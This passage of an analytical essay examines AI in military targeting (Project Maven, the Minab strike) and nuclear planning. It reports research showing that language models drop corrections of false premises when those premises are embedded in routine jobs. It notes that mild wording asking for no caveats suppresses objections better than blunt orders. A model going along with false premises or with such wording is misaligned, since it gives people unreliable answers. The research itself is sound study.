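*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people familiar with the bombing blamed human analysts rather than AI, and said the compound had probably been on a list the United States had compiled over decades. Dolos' *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a blog post on targeting, reaches the same view but allows that AI may have made the rush to a thousand targets possible. According to Just Security's analysis, if Maven took in the old codes without checking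 them, the software did not create the error but may have given it "a false aura of analytical confidence".

Later reporting complicates the third step of the argument. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, the software did more than carry out the task, because it also flagged the weak point in the records.

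They probably had time to check every target again. If comparing a target with recent satellite pictures takes an analyst ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, so checking every target again would have added little to the total.

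Maven's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the Pentagon at the same time. According to Crootof, the department hired about 166 people after 2022 to reduce civilian harm, then eliminated their positions under Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth.

Evidence from earlier operations has a similar gap. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader in Syria, Project Maven's computer vision picked out a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor told reporters that he and two friends, who died, were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. More bombing or looser rules, rather than Maven, could explain the rise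 in deaths. But the raid illustrates the fourth step, because the software added a target without establishing who was in the vehicle.

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). One such change applies to every target at once, as one corrected blast table would have.

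### AI and nuclear command

Much less is public about the use of AI in nuclear forces. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said that AI would help the command make decisions but must never make them. That November the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

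Public discussion of AI in nuclear forces has concentrated on warning and communications. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. In the summer of 2026, Strategic Command's annual symposium drew researchers who study AI in nuclear command, control and communications, including the team described by Cortino (2026) in *IST at STRATCOM*. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also considers planning, and writes that AI could make operational planning for nuclear forces more efficient but that some of its risks are inherent in machine learning. No public document appears to show whether Strategic Command's staff in Omaha uses language models to select targets or predict damage.

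The agreed limits deal with the decision to launch. They would not have prevented the excess in SIOP-62, because people were in the loop throughout. In 1961 the President had full control over whether to order the attack, but little power to make the plan smaller.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that a government is unlikely to let a machine decide to launch, and that the real dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. In September 2026 CNN reported a possible case of miscalculation. During the war with Iran, the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military planes were in the air before anyone found the error. Keating, who retells the story, notes that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI.

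Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs war games at Stanford, told Keating there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question their data. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from. An error in a war plan would develop more slowly than this one, over months of routine work, and no approaching ship would expose it.

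### Do language models question the task?

Unlike the Omaha computers, a language model can object. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models do so in routine work.

The study used 300 requests, each resting on a false claim. One asked for a summary of Einstein's Nobel Prize speech about relativity, although he won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. The models received each request on its own, then in up to ten longer versions that added ordinary job details, such as the user's profession, a format, a word limit and a phrase discouraging extra comment. Another model judged whether each answer corrected the claim or went along with it. The loss rate is the share of claims that a model corrected in the original request but accepted as fact in at least one longer version.

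| Model | Corrected on its own | Never accepted within a job | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

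The loss rates look worse than the failure rate for a single request, because one failure in ten tries was enough to count. By the rule for independent weapons, a model that accepted a false claim in 20 percent of the versions, independently each time, would have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of accepting it at least once in ten, about the figure for GPT-5.1. If it accepted the same claims every time, the rate for a single request would be close to 90 percent. The true rate probably lies between 20 and 90 percent, and even 20 percent is high for a model that corrected 96 percent of the claims when they were presented alone.

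The phrases discouraging extra comment caused most of the drop in objections. In a separate test on four models, a blunt order not to question the premise suppressed objections less effectively than a milder request, in ordinary office wording, to state everything as fact without caveats. This may be because the blunt order resembled instructions that companies train models to refuse.

Chen and colleagues also examined the internal workings of Qwen3.5-9B in 134 cases where it had corrected a false claim presented alone but accepted the same claim as part of a job. The model's measured surprise at the false words was almost the same in both settings, with a correlation of 0.96, so the job had not kept it from registering the error. But in the early stages of processing, it gave the claim only about 60 percent as much attention within a job as it did when the claim was alone. When the researchers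 adjusted the model's internal signals towards correction, it corrected 58 percent of these cases instead of none, so the failure is at least partly repairable. The team queried the commercial models between January and March 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

The Air Force's fifty-word target justifications resembled these requests and left little room for doubts about the method. Using a language model to write them would recreate the conditions in which Chen and colleagues found that corrections disappear.

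The planners' mistake about fire, however, was an omission rather than a false statement. A second paper, *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), is closer to that problem. In one example, a model was asked for the total price of 14 items. When the question gave only the irrelevant fact that the seller, Jones, was born in Ohio, the model answered that it could not work out the total. When the question gave an invented price of $3 each, the model calculated $42 without comment.

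Accepting the $3 is not always wrong, because "given that" can introduce a supposition, and a good assistant should be able to work from one. The paper describes a clearer fault in questions about a text, where models' answers sometimes attributed the invented figure to the passage itself.

If the finding is general, it fits the history uncomfortably well. A missing figure in the damage calculation would have stopped the work until someone supplied it, but with the vulnerability number, no figure was missing. A model that checks whether it has enough figures to finish would have completed the calculation.

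### What has changed since 1960

A language model contains much knowledge from outside the organization that uses it. In 1960 the studies of burning cities were in the files of civil defence offices and RAND, and a planner in Omaha had no routine reason to read them. The public text used to train a model probably includes accounts of Hiroshima, Hamburg and the dispute over Eden's book. If a planner asked the model what a blast-only estimate leaves out, the answer would very likely mention fire in the first few lines.

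That planner would have to ask a model about the assumptions, and the experiment suggests a way to do it. The models corrected between 80 and 99 percent of the false claims when given them without the details of a job. A staff could list the assumptions behind a plan and ask a model about each one separately, with no form to complete and no word limit. This would cost almost nothing. It would work best for assumptions that can be checked against public knowledge. A model could not check a secret estimate of how many interceptors guard a site, such as the one Glenn Kent used in defending the Omaha planners.

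Models may also tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from the failure they studied, which comes from the pressure of a task rather than a tendency to please the user. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes deferring to a source from agreeing with the user. This difference matters in a headquarters because a model that never flattered its commander might still rely on an official database, and the database was wrong at Minab.

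Fluent AI-written prose could lend authority to a plan more easily than the printouts of 1960 did. Kistiakowsky could ask which steps the machine had performed. Readers of a written summary have fewer points at which to ask that, because material from sound and poor sources can read equally smoothly. Crootof cites automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusion. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes labelled an Iranian airliner as a fighter, a plane half its size, and the crew shot it down, killing 290 people.

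The opposing argument is that the same tools make such mistakes easier to find. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the error at Minab, because software can compare satellite pictures over the years and read far more than an analyst can. A simple internet search might have been enough to catch it, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want automatic checks against public maps, with people reviewing any mismatch. In nuclear planning, a model could compare a war plan with the President's directive line by line, or add up the weapons aimed at one city across every option. The civilians who reviewed the plan in the 1980s needed years to do that, though largely because officers withheld the data.

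This argument is strong where the obstacle is labour. It is weaker for the SIOP, because senior officials objected to the omission of fire in 1960 and the method did not change. A model's memorandum would have had no more effect than theirs, and the alerts before Minab reportedly had none either. Outsiders can check a school against public maps without anyone's permission, but they cannot check a nuclear target list, however capable their software, unless someone with authority gives it to them.
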